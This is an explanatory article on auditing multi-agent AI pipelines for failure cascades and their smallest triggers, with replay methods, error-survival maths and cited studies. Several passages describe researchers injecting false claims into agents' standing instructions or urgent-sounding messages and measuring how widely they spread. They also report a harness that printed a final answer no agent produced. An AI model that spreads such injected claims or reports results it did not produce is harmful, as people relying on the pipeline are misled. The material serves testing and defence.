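# Auditing multi-agent AI pipelines for failure cascades and their smallest triggers

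## Agent pipelines and what an audit of one checks

A multi-agent pipeline is a group of AI agents in which some agents work from the output of others. To plan production, for example, a manufacturer might use one agent to forecast sales, a second to turn the forecast into a factory schedule, and a third to book the trucks. A small fault, such as a misread number, can make the whole pipeline fail. A failure cascade occurs when an error in one agent causes errors in others that would otherwise have worked correctly. A trigger is an input, edit or fault that causes a failure the system would not otherwise have had.

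Auditors search for the triggers of failure cascades before ordinary use reveals them, and they prefer small triggers. A small trigger gives whoever repairs the system fewer places to look. It is often also more worrying, because less has to go wrong to start a cascade. Most of the methods come from software testing and from dependability engineering, the study of how computer systems fail and how to keep them running. Language models make these methods harder to apply, mainly because the same pipeline can behave differently on two runs of the same task.

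### Agents, orchestrators and traces

In this field, an agent is a large language model that receives messages, can use tools, and produces messages or actions. The model mostly turns text into text. The software around it, called the scaffolding or the harness, assembles the model's input, carries out its tool calls, stores notes between steps, and determines when to stop. A tool can be a web search, a database, or a payment system, so an agent's mistakes can have effects outside the conversation.

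Engineers connect agents in chains, branching graphs or loops. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, describes several common arrangements. In one, an agent called an orchestrator splits a job into sub-tasks, assigns them to specialised agents and assembles the results. The specialised agents generally do not see the whole task, so if the orchestrator describes a sub-task wrongly, they have little to check the description against. Other arrangements have no central agent. For example, an HR agent that processes new hires may deal directly with an IT agent that sets up accounts and a finance agent that sets up pay.

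Information also travels through shared memory, a store such as a database or a running list of facts that several agents read and write. An error there can reach an agent, possibly much later, that never exchanged a message with the agent that wrote it. An auditor therefore works from the trace, the ordered record of a run's messages, tool calls, memory reads and writes, and results.

### A misread sales figure

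Reid and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical manufacturer. Its forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" as "105K units" on a bar chart in a quarterly sales report. A procurement agent then places rush orders for materials, a production planning agent rearranges the factory and books overtime, and a logistics agent reserves a fleet of trucks and warehouse space in three states. The company has committed millions by the time its managers notice.

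The running example from here on is adapted from that scenario. A salesperson writes in a note that the company should expect demand for "105.000" units. In much of continental Europe a dot separates thousands, so the note means 105,000. The forecasting agent takes the dot for a decimal point and reads 105. It passes that figure to a production agent, which schedules 105 units, a thousandth of the expected demand, and to a logistics agent, which books transport for 105 units. It also passes the figure to a checking agent, which compares both plans with the forecast, finds that they match and approves them.

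This example is adapted from Reid and colleagues, who describe the manufacturer, its forecasting, production and logistics agents, and the single misread figure. They also list number formats for testing the forecasting agent, including "105,000" and "105.000,00". The adaptation replaces the chart with a written note, adds the string "105.000" and its misreading as 105, adds the checking agent, and removes the procurement agent. It also changes the result of the mistake from buying far too much to making far too little.

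### From fault to failure

The standard vocabulary for such a chain of events comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which defines three terms that people tend to use interchangeably. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error. By this definition, naming a fault takes judgement. One investigator might blame the salesperson's number format, another the forecasting agent's handling of dots, and another the company for never agreeing on a format.

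A fault can also be dormant. The forecasting agent's tendency to treat a dot as a decimal point does no harm while every note uses commas for thousands. The note with "105.000" activates the fault and produces an error, the value 105 in the agent's working state. When the agent sends that value to other agents, it fails in its service to them. Avižienis and colleagues describe one component's failure as an external fault to any component that uses its service, where it can cause a new error, and the sequence can repeat. Here, the new error is the production agent's schedule for 105 units. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) applies the same scheme to the boundary between an agent and its tools. A tool server that returns an error message, a late answer or a result in the wrong format is an external fault from the agent's side.

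In an audit of the whole pipeline, it is clearer to use "failure" only for wrong behaviour of the pipeline as a whole, and "error" for what goes wrong inside a single agent. Many errors never cause a failure. Redundancy, deliberate or not, can block them, the system may never use the wrong part of its state, or something may overwrite that part before it is used. If the checking agent had compared the schedule with last year's sales, 105 would have stood out and the error could have been stopped at that step.

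Failed pipelines often contain missed chances to catch an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, a message or observation in the trace contradicted the error before the failure became visible. Agents acted on that evidence in 7 of those 68. Faults also entered early, at a median of 18 percent of the way into the run in the larger of the study's two collections. A language model annotated the runs, and its labels were not checked against human ones, so the exact shares may change. Because the sample contains only failures, it cannot show how often agents catch an error and save the run.

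### Why testing each agent alone is not enough

Suppose the manufacturer tests its agents one at a time. Given a forecast of 105, the production agent correctly schedules 105 units, and the logistics agent correctly books transport for 105. The checking agent correctly confirms that the plans match the forecast. The forecasting agent also passes if every note in its test set uses commas to separate thousands. The pipeline still fails when an office in Germany sends a note that uses periods instead.

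The forecasting agent did need a better test, and Reid and colleagues recommend feeding it one number format after another and measuring the error rate for each. But somebody has to think of each format first, and the test doesn't show what the other agents do with a wrong figure. Reid and colleagues write that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents", so they also recommend putting the single wrong figure into a sandboxed copy of the whole system and adding up the resulting costs in materials, overtime and transport.

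Neumann and Singh (2026) observe in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that many audits examine a model, a system prompt or a safety filter separately, mostly leaving everything else unchanged, and therefore overlook how the effects of these components combine. Audits of finished applications examine the final behaviour but typically observe only some of the components that lead to it. They can therefore detect that something happened without showing why, or which combination of components produced it.

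One example is a company's mental-health chatbot. An employee writes about feeling overwhelmed, a database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the case as a crisis. The result is a formal report about a passing moment of stress. An auditor who tested only the classifier would not see what the database feeds it, and one who saw only the report would not know which step had treated the case as a crisis. Often no single party can see all the components because different organisations run them. When agents choose their own tools, the components can also change from one run to the next.

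Neumann and Singh use "cascade" more broadly than dependability engineers would, for any cumulative interaction of components, including interactions that dampen an effect. They base their argument on a survey of existing audits and run no experiment to count missed failures, so they give good reason to think that partial audits miss combined effects but don't estimate how many. Tests of single agents still take few resources and are worth doing, but they cannot establish whether the pipeline is safe.

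### What an auditor needs before the search

An auditor first needs a way to run the pipeline without real-world consequences. Usually this is a simulation or sandbox, where the real agents act on a stand-in for the outside world, so the logistics agent can book trucks without sending any. Reid and colleagues would include every agent with its model, prompts and tools, the messaging system and databases between them, and any guardrails. The agents should have the same configuration as in real use, because a reworded prompt or one extra tool can change behaviour so much that the auditor is in effect testing a different agent. Even a careful simulation simplifies the real world, so Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying a failure rate *p* observed in simulation by a safety factor *n*, with a larger *n* for a less trustworthy simulation. They offer no formula for *n*, so the product encourages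 caution but hardly measures the real failure rate.

The auditor also needs a rule that decides whether a run failed. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, reports that faulty runs often finish without a hard error signal. It also reports that language models acting as judges can disagree about the cause of a failure even when given identical inputs and definitions. In the running example, every agent finishes normally and the checking agent reports success. A rule that the plans must match the forecast would let this run pass.

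A useful rule therefore compares the outcome with something the pipeline did not produce. Wang and colleagues write a task specification as *S* = (*G*, *I*, *A*, *B*), where *G* is a condition on the final state, *I* a set of conditions that must hold wherever they apply, *A* the authorised actions and *B* the budget. For the manufacturer, these might be:

- *G*: the schedule is within 5 percent of 105,000 units.
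- *I*: booked transport never exceeds planned production.
- *A*: agents may draft orders but not send them.
- *B*: the run uses at most 50 model calls.

The auditor can state *G* because they wrote the test note and know what it means. All four conditions are contracts, meaning conditions on a run that a program can check. The auditor still has to decide in advance how to classify a run in which the pipeline stops and asks a person what the dot means. Such a stop produces no schedule but does no damage, and Wang and colleagues count it as safe termination where the specification permits it.

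A trace needs to include what the harness did as well as what the agents wrote, because a log of the agents' messages alone can mislead. Wang and colleagues scanned the logs of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system with an orchestrator and several specialised agents. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had stopped the orchestrator, and in 25 of those the harness had then printed a final answer that no agent produced. The original annotators had blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of the 25. This finding comes from a plain text search, so it does not depend on a model's judgement. A trace can also include the agents' written reasoning, though Reid and colleagues warn that this text may not reflect the computation behind an action.

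Last, the auditor needs a way to replay a run with one thing changed and observe the effect. Rerunning the pipeline is a poor substitute because models sample their output at random, tools return new results, and hosted models change over time. According to the documentation of the recorder *NovaFabric* (2026), the same prompt a month later is a new experiment. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured the problem on 536 failed runs from three multi-agent frameworks. Even with the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, set to zero, a plain rerun reproduced the original failure only 67.97 percent of the time, and all three of three reruns did so in 41.42 percent of cases.

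Luan and colleagues instead store the task, the starting state, the configuration, the order of events and their dependencies, and the result of every model and tool call. During replay, the pipeline runs again from the beginning, but for each call the replay software checks the request against the record and returns the stored result. At a chosen point, the software switches back to live calls. An auditor could hold the manufacturer's run fixed until the forecasting agent sends its message, change 105 to 105,000 in that message, and let the other agents continue.

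With this method the failure recurred 80.78 percent of the time, and three times out of three in 52.43 percent of cases. That is better but far from certain, and everything after the switch can still turn out differently. The method also assumes that the pipeline's own code behaves identically when it receives identical results, and that someone resets any database the earlier run changed. A changed agent may make a request that is not in the record, so *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) calls for an explicit rule for unmatched requests. According to the same paper, a fixed random seed does not guarantee an exact repeat. Because chance still affects the results, the auditor has to repeat runs.

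Replay can also turn a recorded failure into a permanent test after the audit. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) does this by serving some calls from the record and running the rest live with new code. In an evaluation on six recorded failures with simulated model calls, the tests failed with the faulty code and passed with the repaired code every time.

### MAST and the study of real failures

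Much of the empirical work on these failures builds on MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2025. It sorts failures into 14 modes under three categories, and its dataset holds more than 1,600 annotated traces. The modes include disobeying the task specification, repeating steps, failing to ask for clarification, stopping too early and verifying a result incorrectly. Luan and colleagues derived their own failure categories from MAST, and Wang and colleagues used some of its traces.

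A MAST label describes a symptom. Wang and colleagues labelled 44 of their runs "incorrect verification" and then looked for the origin of each failure. They found 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabricated facts or results, 6 garbled handoffs between agents, 4 misread observations and 2 defective task descriptions. The manufacturer's checking agent would receive the same label, but an auditor would need the trace to find that the failure began with the dot in the sales note.

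The taxonomy also reflects the systems it was based on, in which agents shared an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that each keep their own private context, as they might when separate companies run them. Some MAST failure modes, such as the loss of a shared conversation history, do not arise in these teams. The teams also fail in ways that MAST does not include, such as never discovering that one agent has a particular capability.

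## When a failure counts as a cascade

A failure counts as a cascade only if an upstream error causes errors in agents that would have worked correctly without it. Several agents in the manufacturer's pipeline ended up with wrong figures, but that is not enough to show a cascade. To test for one, an auditor replays the run with only the upstream error corrected. With the forecasting agent's message corrected from 105 to 105,000, the production agent schedules 105,000 units, the logistics agent books transport for 105,000, and the checking agent is right to approve both plans, so the failure is a cascade.

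A cascade requires an error upstream, so a committee of agents that changes its verdict after a harmless rewording of the task has a different problem. Agents downstream can follow their instructions and still produce errors, as the production agent did with its schedule.

Because replays vary, the auditor compares error rates over repeated runs. Suppose the production agent's schedule is wrong in 18 of 20 runs with the bad forecast and in 1 of 20 with the corrected one. The bad forecast then raises the error rate from 5% to 90%, an estimated effect of 85 percentage points.

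The comparison runs have to keep the rest of the pipeline in place. Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026), in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, passed political judgements along chains of three agents, and some chains started from manipulated input. The mix of models in a chain seemed to matter when they compared each agent with its own judgement in isolation, but the difference disappeared when they compared whole chains with identical chains that had no manipulated input. Passing a judgement along shifted it even without manipulation, so using the isolated baseline would have meant counting that ordinary drift as part of the manipulation's spread.

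### Failures that resemble a cascade

A long pipeline can fail often without any cascade. If a job has 20 steps that must all succeed, and each independently succeeds 95 percent of the time, the whole job succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. Nearly two thirds of runs fail, although no error caused another. Making one step perfect raises the success rate only to about 38 percent, but in a cascade, repairing the step where the error began can rescue the whole run.

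Common-cause failure is harder to recognise. Agents that run on the same model share its training, so they can make the same mistake without influencing each other. Suppose the forecasting and logistics agents run on the same model, and each reads the salesperson's note directly. Both misread "105.000" as 105. The trace shows the wrong number in one agent and then in the other, as it would in a cascade, but correcting the forecast doesn't correct the transport booking.

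Agreement between such agents is weak evidence that they are right. If two agents each misread 5 percent of notes independently, both misread the same note 0.25 percent of the time. If they always misread the same notes, both are wrong 5 percent of the time, which is 20 times as often.

Real failures can combine all of this. Suppose the production agent sees only the forecast, while the logistics agent sees both the forecast and the note and trusts its own reading of the note. The logistics agent also misreads a delivery calendar and books the trucks for the wrong week. An auditor could replay the run with one change at a time:

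| What the auditor changes | Units scheduled | Transport booked | Week of the trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 105 | 105 units | Wrong |
| The forecast message, to 105,000 | 105,000 | 105 units | Wrong |
| The sales note, to "105,000" | 105,000 | 105,000 units | Wrong |
| The calendar reading | 105 | 105 units | Right |

Correcting the forecast repairs the schedule, so the bad schedule is part of a cascade. The transport booking would still be wrong, because it and the bad forecast have a common cause, the ambiguous dot that the model misreads. The wrong week is an independent error, so the run would have failed even if the cascade had been stopped. The definition therefore works best when an auditor applies it to each downstream error separately.

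Testing one correction at a time can miss the causes of a failure when either of two errors is enough to produce it. Suppose the logistics agent books 105 units if either the forecast or its reading of the note gives that figure. Correcting only one of them leaves the booking unchanged, so the auditor might conclude that neither matters. The booking changes only when the auditor corrects both.

### The chance of surviving every handoff

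Once an error can cause others, the next question is how far it travels. In a chain, let *s*₁ be the probability that an error survives the first handoff, *s*₂ the probability that an error which got that far survives the second, and so on. A chain of *n* agents has *n* − 1 handoffs, so the probability that the error reaches the end is

P(survival) = *s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₙ₋₁

If an error by the first agent has a 90 percent chance of being passed on at each handoff, it reaches the end of a four-agent chain 73 percent of the time and the end of a ten-agent chain 39 percent of the time.

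In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) measured the survival of errors in a chain of four agents that writes financial reports. A researcher agent extracts figures from company filings, an analyst computes changes and ratios, a writer turns them into prose, and a reviewer checks the text for consistency without access to the filings. Singh and Pawar altered 346 numbers in the researcher's output across 140 questions, mostly by 15 to 40 percent, and let the other agents continue.

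Without any added checks, their software found the wrong numbers in the researcher's output in 96.8 percent of cases, in the analyst's in 92.2 percent, in the writer's in 65.9 percent and in the reviewer's in 60.7 percent. (The first figure is below 100 because the software missed some number formats.) Dividing each share by the one before gives the survival rates at the three handoffs:

- researcher to analyst: 92.2 / 96.8 = 0.95
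- analyst to writer: 65.9 / 92.2 = 0.71
- writer to reviewer: 60.7 / 65.9 = 0.92

Their product is 0.63. Most of the loss happened when the writer condensed the analysis. The reviewer removed only about 8 percent of the wrong numbers that reached it. The calculation assumes that every wrong number late in the chain was also present earlier. It may also understate the damage, since a wrong cost figure can drop out of the text while a growth rate calculated from it remains.

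Singh and Pawar instead report escape probabilities, the share of errors that an automatic check missed at each handoff. The check compared numbers with reference values and attached corrections for the next agent. It missed 24.6 percent of errors at the first handoff, 48.3 percent at the second and 89.3 percent at the third. Singh and Pawar conclude that errors become nearly impossible to catch once a writer has embedded them in prose.

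The figure of 89.3 percent overstates the difficulty because it is a share of all 346 errors, and only 24.6 percent of them were still present when the third check ran. That check caught 10.7 percent of the original errors, which would be over two fifths of those still present.

Multiplying the three escape probabilities gives 10.6 percent, but 23.1 percent of the errors got past all three checks. The formula assumes independent failures, and these checks had a common-cause failure because all three used the same matching method. The first check missed 24.6 percent of the errors, and the second and third together caught only 1.5 percentage points of those. Singh and Pawar attribute part of the gap between their model and their data to reformatted numbers, which would make every copy of the same check fail.

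Checking early still helped a lot. With checks at every handoff, 16.2 percent of the wrong numbers reached the final report, compared with 58.4 percent with a single check at the end. Some of that difference comes from the design, because the check at the end could report errors but not correct them. The checks also had reference values to compare with, which a company may not have for a new sales note.

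### Loops, networks and the threshold at one

In a network, an agent can pass an error to several others, and in a loop it can get the error back. A useful measure from epidemiology is *R*, the average number of further agents to which one agent passes the error. If *R* is 0.5, one agent's error reaches an average of half an agent in the next generation, then a quarter in the one after. When *R* is below one, the expected total, including the original agent, is 1 / (1 − *R*), which is two agents at *R* = 0.5 and ten at *R* = 0.9. When *R* is above one, each generation is larger on average than the last until the error has no new agents to reach or something stops it.

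Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, derive this threshold from a model of how agents adopt a false claim. Let *s*ᵢ(*t*) be the probability that agent *i* relies on the claim in round *t*. In each round, an agent drops the claim with probability δ, and each agent holding the claim passes it to a given reader with probability β. This gives

*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ) *s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β *s*ⱼ(*t*))]

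where the product runs over the agents whose output agent *i* reads. The last bracket is the probability that at least one of them succeeds in passing the claim on.

While few agents hold the claim, it spreads if βρ(*A*) > δ, where β is the chance per round that a holder passes the claim to a given reader and δ is the chance per round that a holder drops it. The matrix *A* records who reads whom, and its spectral radius ρ(*A*) is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. If every agent has *k* readers, ρ(*A*) equals *k*. An agent then holds the claim for about 1/δ rounds and passes it to about β*k* readers in each, for a total of about *R* = β*k*/δ readers. With three readers per agent, β = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, *R* is 0.6 and the claim tends to die out. Doubling β raises *R* to 1.2, which is above the growth threshold of 1.

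The threshold does not show how far a claim will spread through a one-way chain. When a network contains no loops, ρ(*A*) is zero whatever the value of β, so the formula predicts no sustained growth, but the claim can still reach every agent once as it passes down the chain. Xie and colleagues tracked a meaningless codeword through a chain of five agents, and it reached 92 percent of them. For chains, the right calculation is the product of survival probabilities.

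Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, show that whether adding connections makes a network more dangerous depends on what each new connection carries. If an agent sends its full message to every reader, *R* rises in proportion to the number of readers. If it divides a fixed amount of communication among them, each connection weakens as the number grows, and *R* stays the same in their model.

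Connections also help, because agents can compare answers. Niu and colleagues consider a network of 32 agents, each of which is right 65 percent of the time on its own and takes a majority vote with its neighbours. An agent needs 16 neighbours to be right 90 percent of the time. If each connection carries an average of 0.12 exposures to a false claim while the sender holds it, and agents adopt the claim in a third of exposures, *R* is 0.64 with 16 neighbours and stays below one with up to 24. If agents adopt the claim in two thirds of exposures, *R* is 1.28 with 16 neighbours, so no network can both reach 90 percent accuracy and keep *R* below one.

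The voting calculation assumes that agents make independent mistakes. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that shared training errors break this assumption, so 16 copies of one model may add much less reliability than the formula predicts.

The threshold at *R* = 1 is also less sharp in small networks. Niu and colleagues simulated networks of 32 agents and counted an outbreak when a false claim reached at least seven of them. With the lower adoption rate, outbreaks occurred in 4.6 percent of simulations at *R* = 0.64 and in 19.6 percent at *R* = 1.20, with no jump at *R* = 1. *R* is at best a rough warning in a pipeline of four or five agents.

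### When errors spread

Xie and colleagues tested six agent frameworks, each running three or four agents. Two pass work down a chain, two have a central agent direct the others (a star), and two have all agents read a shared conversation (a mesh). They put a plausible but outdated notice about a data source into one agent's standing instructions. They counted another agent as having adopted the claim if it asserted or relied on it, but not if it rejected it. They defined a false consensus as the share of agents holding the claim passing a set level and staying above it for several rounds.

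In five of the six frameworks, every agent adopted the claim. In the sixth, a chain, 89.2 percent did on average. The claim moved down the chains one agent at a time. In the stars, it spread to the other agents once the central agent had adopted it, and in the meshes it reached every agent within three steps. A reviewer agent did not reliably stop it.

These results are close to a worst case, because developers use standing instructions to tell an agent what to take as given, and an agent that accepts them is working as intended. Xie and colleagues also tested false claims sent as ordinary messages. When the message stated the claim plainly, the claim rarely reached the final result in most settings. The main exception was the chain framework MetaGPT, where the claim reached the final result in 46.7 percent of runs on multi-step mathematics problems.

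When the message made the claim sound authoritative or urgent, the share rose to between 77 and 100 percent in every setting except CrewAI, a star framework, where it stayed between 32 and 52 percent. So the networks that stopped most plain errors still spread persuasive ones. An auditor could not have predicted this, or the difference between CrewAI and the other star framework, from a diagram of which agents talk to each other.

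Xie and colleagues also argue that a false consensus becomes harder to reverse the longer it lasts. They measure this by counting the rounds of erroneous text before a correction, which came to 1.0 for a correction at step 2 and 3.9 for one at step 6. That count rises with delay almost by definition. It shows that a later correction has more erroneous text to fix, but not that agents resist it more.

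### When errors fade

The best evidence that agents can damp an error comes from Hsu and colleagues, because they compared every chain with a matched chain. They studied the 2025 campaign to recall politicians in Taiwan. For each of 32 officials, three agents in turn judged whether voters should remove the official, on a scale from −1 to +1, and each passed its judgement and reasons to the next. All three agents had the same official evidence, but the first also saw ten social media comments, mostly in favour of recall.

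The comments moved the first agent's judgement by 0.171 towards recall. The shift fell to 0.105 at the second agent and 0.078 at the third, less than half its original size. But the share that remained after each handoff rose from 61 percent to 74 percent, and three agents are too few to show whether the influence would vanish in a longer chain.

To trace the influence, Hsu and colleagues asked each model to judge every case from the official evidence alone. In 366 of 576 handoffs, the agent received a judgement that differed from the one its model had reached alone. The receiving agent changed the inherited judgement in 42 percent of these cases, and on average the agents moved about a quarter of the way back to their model's own judgement. Larger disagreements led to larger corrections. Hsu and colleagues call this re-anchoring.

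A recall vote has no correct answer, so the experiment measured influence rather than error. Only 4.9 percent of the first agents' written reasons repeated a claim from the comments, but among the rest, the judgement still moved by 0.147 on average. Comparing the matched runs revealed this shift, which an auditor could easily miss by reading the traces alone.

Damping also appears in factual writing. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and all earlier answers. They split every answer into single claims and scored how far the claims lacked factual support, where zero is best. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last.

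However, the reported averages imply that GPT-5.3 wrote every first answer and LLaMA-3-70B every third one, so the improvement could simply mean that LLaMA makes fewer unsupported claims. In an additional test with other orders, GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it answered first and 0.33 or 0.34 when it answered last. The same model did better when it had earlier answers to work from, which suggests that some of the damping was real.

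Jamshidi and colleagues also followed individual claims from one agent to the next. Agents corrected 35.2 percent of them and weakened 19.4 percent, while 21.3 percent were errors that remained and 7.3 percent were errors that got worse. Agents also deleted 11.4 percent and overcorrected 3.8 percent, which may explain why factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 as the hallucination score improved, since an agent can lower its count of unsupported claims by writing less. The study had no matched runs without the first agent's errors, so it measured the net change in quality rather than what each error caused.

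How quickly an influence fades also depends on its subject. In *ValueFlow*, Liu, Liu and Shen (2026) studied how agents respond when others express strong views about values such as friendship or public image. They defined an agent's susceptibility as the change in its score when the average score of the agents it reads changes by one point. Across 56 values, mean susceptibility ranged from 0.32 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.61 for Gemma3-27B.

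Liu and colleagues then altered the views of the first layer of agents in a network where each layer reads the one before. The shift persisted through the layers for a value with a susceptibility of 0.98 but faded early for one with a susceptibility of 0.28. If each layer passed on a share of the shift equal to the susceptibility, 94 percent would remain after three layers in the first case and 2 percent in the second. Agents on the same model in the same network can therefore damp one message and preserve another.

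### What separates spreading from dying out

Agents stop errors most convincingly when they have their own evidence. Niu and colleagues tested this with six Grok 4.3 agents answering questions about invented situations. Each agent had a private source with a stated reliability between 74 and 90 percent. One agent then spread a false answer with a stated reliability of 80 percent. The other agents adopted it if their own source was less reliable than that and rejected it if their source was more reliable.

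The researchers repeated the test with two, four and five connections per agent. The average number of agents that adopted the false answer directly from the first one rose from 0.67 to 1.33 to 1.67 because more agents heard it. A third of the agents that heard it adopted it in each case. In the fully connected network, this first generation averaged more than one agent, but the answer spread no further because the remaining agents had better evidence. The test was easy because the reliabilities were stated, whereas agents in a real pipeline seldom know how far to trust a message. Grok followed the stated numbers in all 420 decisions.

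The manufacturer's production and checking agents have no such evidence, because both depend on the forecast for information about demand. Without the company filings, Singh and Pawar's reviewer had no such evidence either.

Separate evidence may not be enough if the same model reads all of it. In the experiment by Hsu and colleagues, agents repeated the judgement they received in 76 percent of cases when the sender ran on the same model, and in 53 percent when it ran on a different one. But single-model chains did not shift measurably more overall than mixed chains, so using several models is a reasonable precaution that has not been proven to work.

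Keeping bad input away from later agents has a smaller effect than one might expect. When Hsu and colleagues showed the comments to all three agents instead of only the first, the shift in the second and third was larger by 0.032. The content of the handoff also mattered. The later agents' judgements were 0.097 from their evidence-only judgements after a full handoff, but only 0.021 when they received the judgement without its reasons, though this comparison did not use matched chains. This result may not apply to the manufacturer, where the bare number causes the damage.

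Isolation can be much stronger if software removes false claims from messages. Xie and colleagues built a filter that splits each message into claims, compares them with a record of confirmed claims, and sends messages that contradict the record back for correction. Depending on how strictly the filter checked uncertain claims, it kept the false claim out of the final result in an average of 89 to 94 percent of runs across three frameworks and several kinds of false message. With detection on but blocking off, only 3.1 percent of runs ended without the false claim, barely more than the 2.2 percent with no defence.

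Where an error enters can matter more than the number of connections between agents. In the two star frameworks, a false claim that began with the central agent reached every agent. When it began with one of the other agents, the central agent limited its spread, and Xie and colleagues measured infection rates of 15.9 percent in CrewAI and 9.7 percent in LangGraph.

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that one faulty agent lowered performance by 23.7 percent in linear systems but by only 5.5 percent in hierarchical ones. The work began in 2024 and used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The hierarchies were resilient to errors from the debaters and problem solvers, but the experiment did not test what happens when the judge above them is wrong.

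Position also matters in far larger groups. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulated populations in which pairs of agents try to agree on one of two words. Once 10,000 agents had settled on a word, the researchers added a minority that always used the other one. In the network with the most uneven connections, a minority of 3 percent could typically overturn the convention if it occupied the best-connected positions. It took 16 percent in random positions and 35 percent in the least connected ones.

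These agents were agreeing on a convention rather than a fact. The minority also never changed its choice, whereas an agent in a pipeline may make a mistake only once. The simulation used tables of the models' typical choices in place of live models. Its results support the ranking of positions more than any particular percentage. In the manufacturer's pipeline, the forecasting agent holds the corresponding position, and every other agent reads its output.

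## What counts as the smallest trigger

Different changes can make the same pipeline fail, and which one is smallest depends on how the auditor measures size. An auditor might count changed characters, changed tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes), injected faults or agents made faulty.

Suppose the manufacturer has partly repaired its pipeline. The forecasting agent now reads two notes, one from the salesperson and one from the regional manager, and stops to ask a person if their figures disagree. It then saves its forecast in a shared memory, where the other agents read it. When both notes say "105,000", the run passes. An auditor finds two triggers:

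- Both notes use a dot instead of a comma. The forecasting agent reads 105 twice, finds no disagreement and continues.
- The shared memory returns last quarter's forecast of 80,000 units. The other agents plan for 80,000, and the checking agent approves the plans because they match.

| Measure of size | Dots in both notes | Old forecast from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Characters changed | 2 | About 600, the whole forecast message |
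| Faults injected | 2 | 1 |
| Agents made faulty | 0 | 0 |

The dots are the smaller trigger if the auditor counts characters, but the old forecast is smaller if the auditor counts faults. Huang and colleagues varied the number of faulty agents in their work on resilience, but that number cannot distinguish these two triggers because the auditor has not tampered with any agent. It is better suited to measuring how many broken agents a system can tolerate.

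A weighted cost puts different kinds of change on one scale. Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026), in *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*, propose

cost = *c*₁ × (tokens changed) + *c*₂ × (boundary faults) + *c*₃ × η

where a boundary fault is a disturbance such as a forced timeout on an external call, and η is how strongly the auditor distorts a response. The auditor looks for the cheapest change that breaks at least one contract. If a changed token and a boundary fault each cost 1, and each dot changes one token, the dots cost 2 and the old forecast costs 1. If a boundary fault costs 5, the dots are cheaper. Paduraru and colleagues intend the cost to reflect how intrusive a change is, but they report no experiments, so an auditor has little evidence for choosing one set of weights over another.

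The auditor also has to decide which changes to allow, because a search for the smallest trigger is informative only when those changes resemble faults that could really happen. Changing "105,000" to "905,000" in both notes takes only two characters, but a pipeline that then schedules 905,000 units has processed its input correctly. If the auditor may edit messages between agents, changing one digit of the forecast will usually cause a failure, but the auditor learns little except that the other agents use the forecast without checking it.

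### A change, a failing part and a sufficient part

People also use "smallest trigger" to mean three different things. The original pipeline illustrates the difference, again with a single sales note but now 40 words long. Let *F*(*x*) = 1 if the run on input *x* fails and 0 if it passes.

- **The smallest change that makes a passing input fail.** The auditor starts from an *x* with *F*(*x*) = 0 and looks for the nearest *x*′ with *F*(*x*′) = 1. If the note says "105,000", swapping the comma for a dot is enough, so the change is one character.
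- **The smallest failing part.** The auditor starts from a failing note and looks for the smallest set *S* of its words that still fails when all the others are deleted. The 40 words shrink to one, "105.000".
- **The smallest sufficient part.** This is the smallest *S* such that every input that agrees with *x* on *S* fails, whatever the rest says. The word "105.000" does not qualify if the forecasting agent reads it correctly in a note that also says "we use dots for thousands".

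The size of the smallest trigger depends on how it is defined. In *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002) studied an 896-line web page that crashed the Mozilla browser when printed. They reduced the page to eight characters that still caused the crash, an HTML tag for a selection menu. When they looked instead for a minimal difference between a passing page and a failing one, they found a single character, the tag's opening bracket. Adding the bracket caused a crash only because the rest of the tag was already there.

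If the remainder is allowed to be empty, a sufficient part cannot be smaller than the smallest failing part, because a part *S* that fails whatever the rest contains also fails when the rest is empty. The smallest change can be smaller than both because the unchanged text contributes to the failure.

The distinction between changes and sufficient parts has a formal counterpart in research on explaining classifier decisions. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) defines an abductive explanation as a minimal set of input features whose values guarantee the model's prediction, whatever values the other features take. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values can be changed to alter the prediction while the other features stay fixed.

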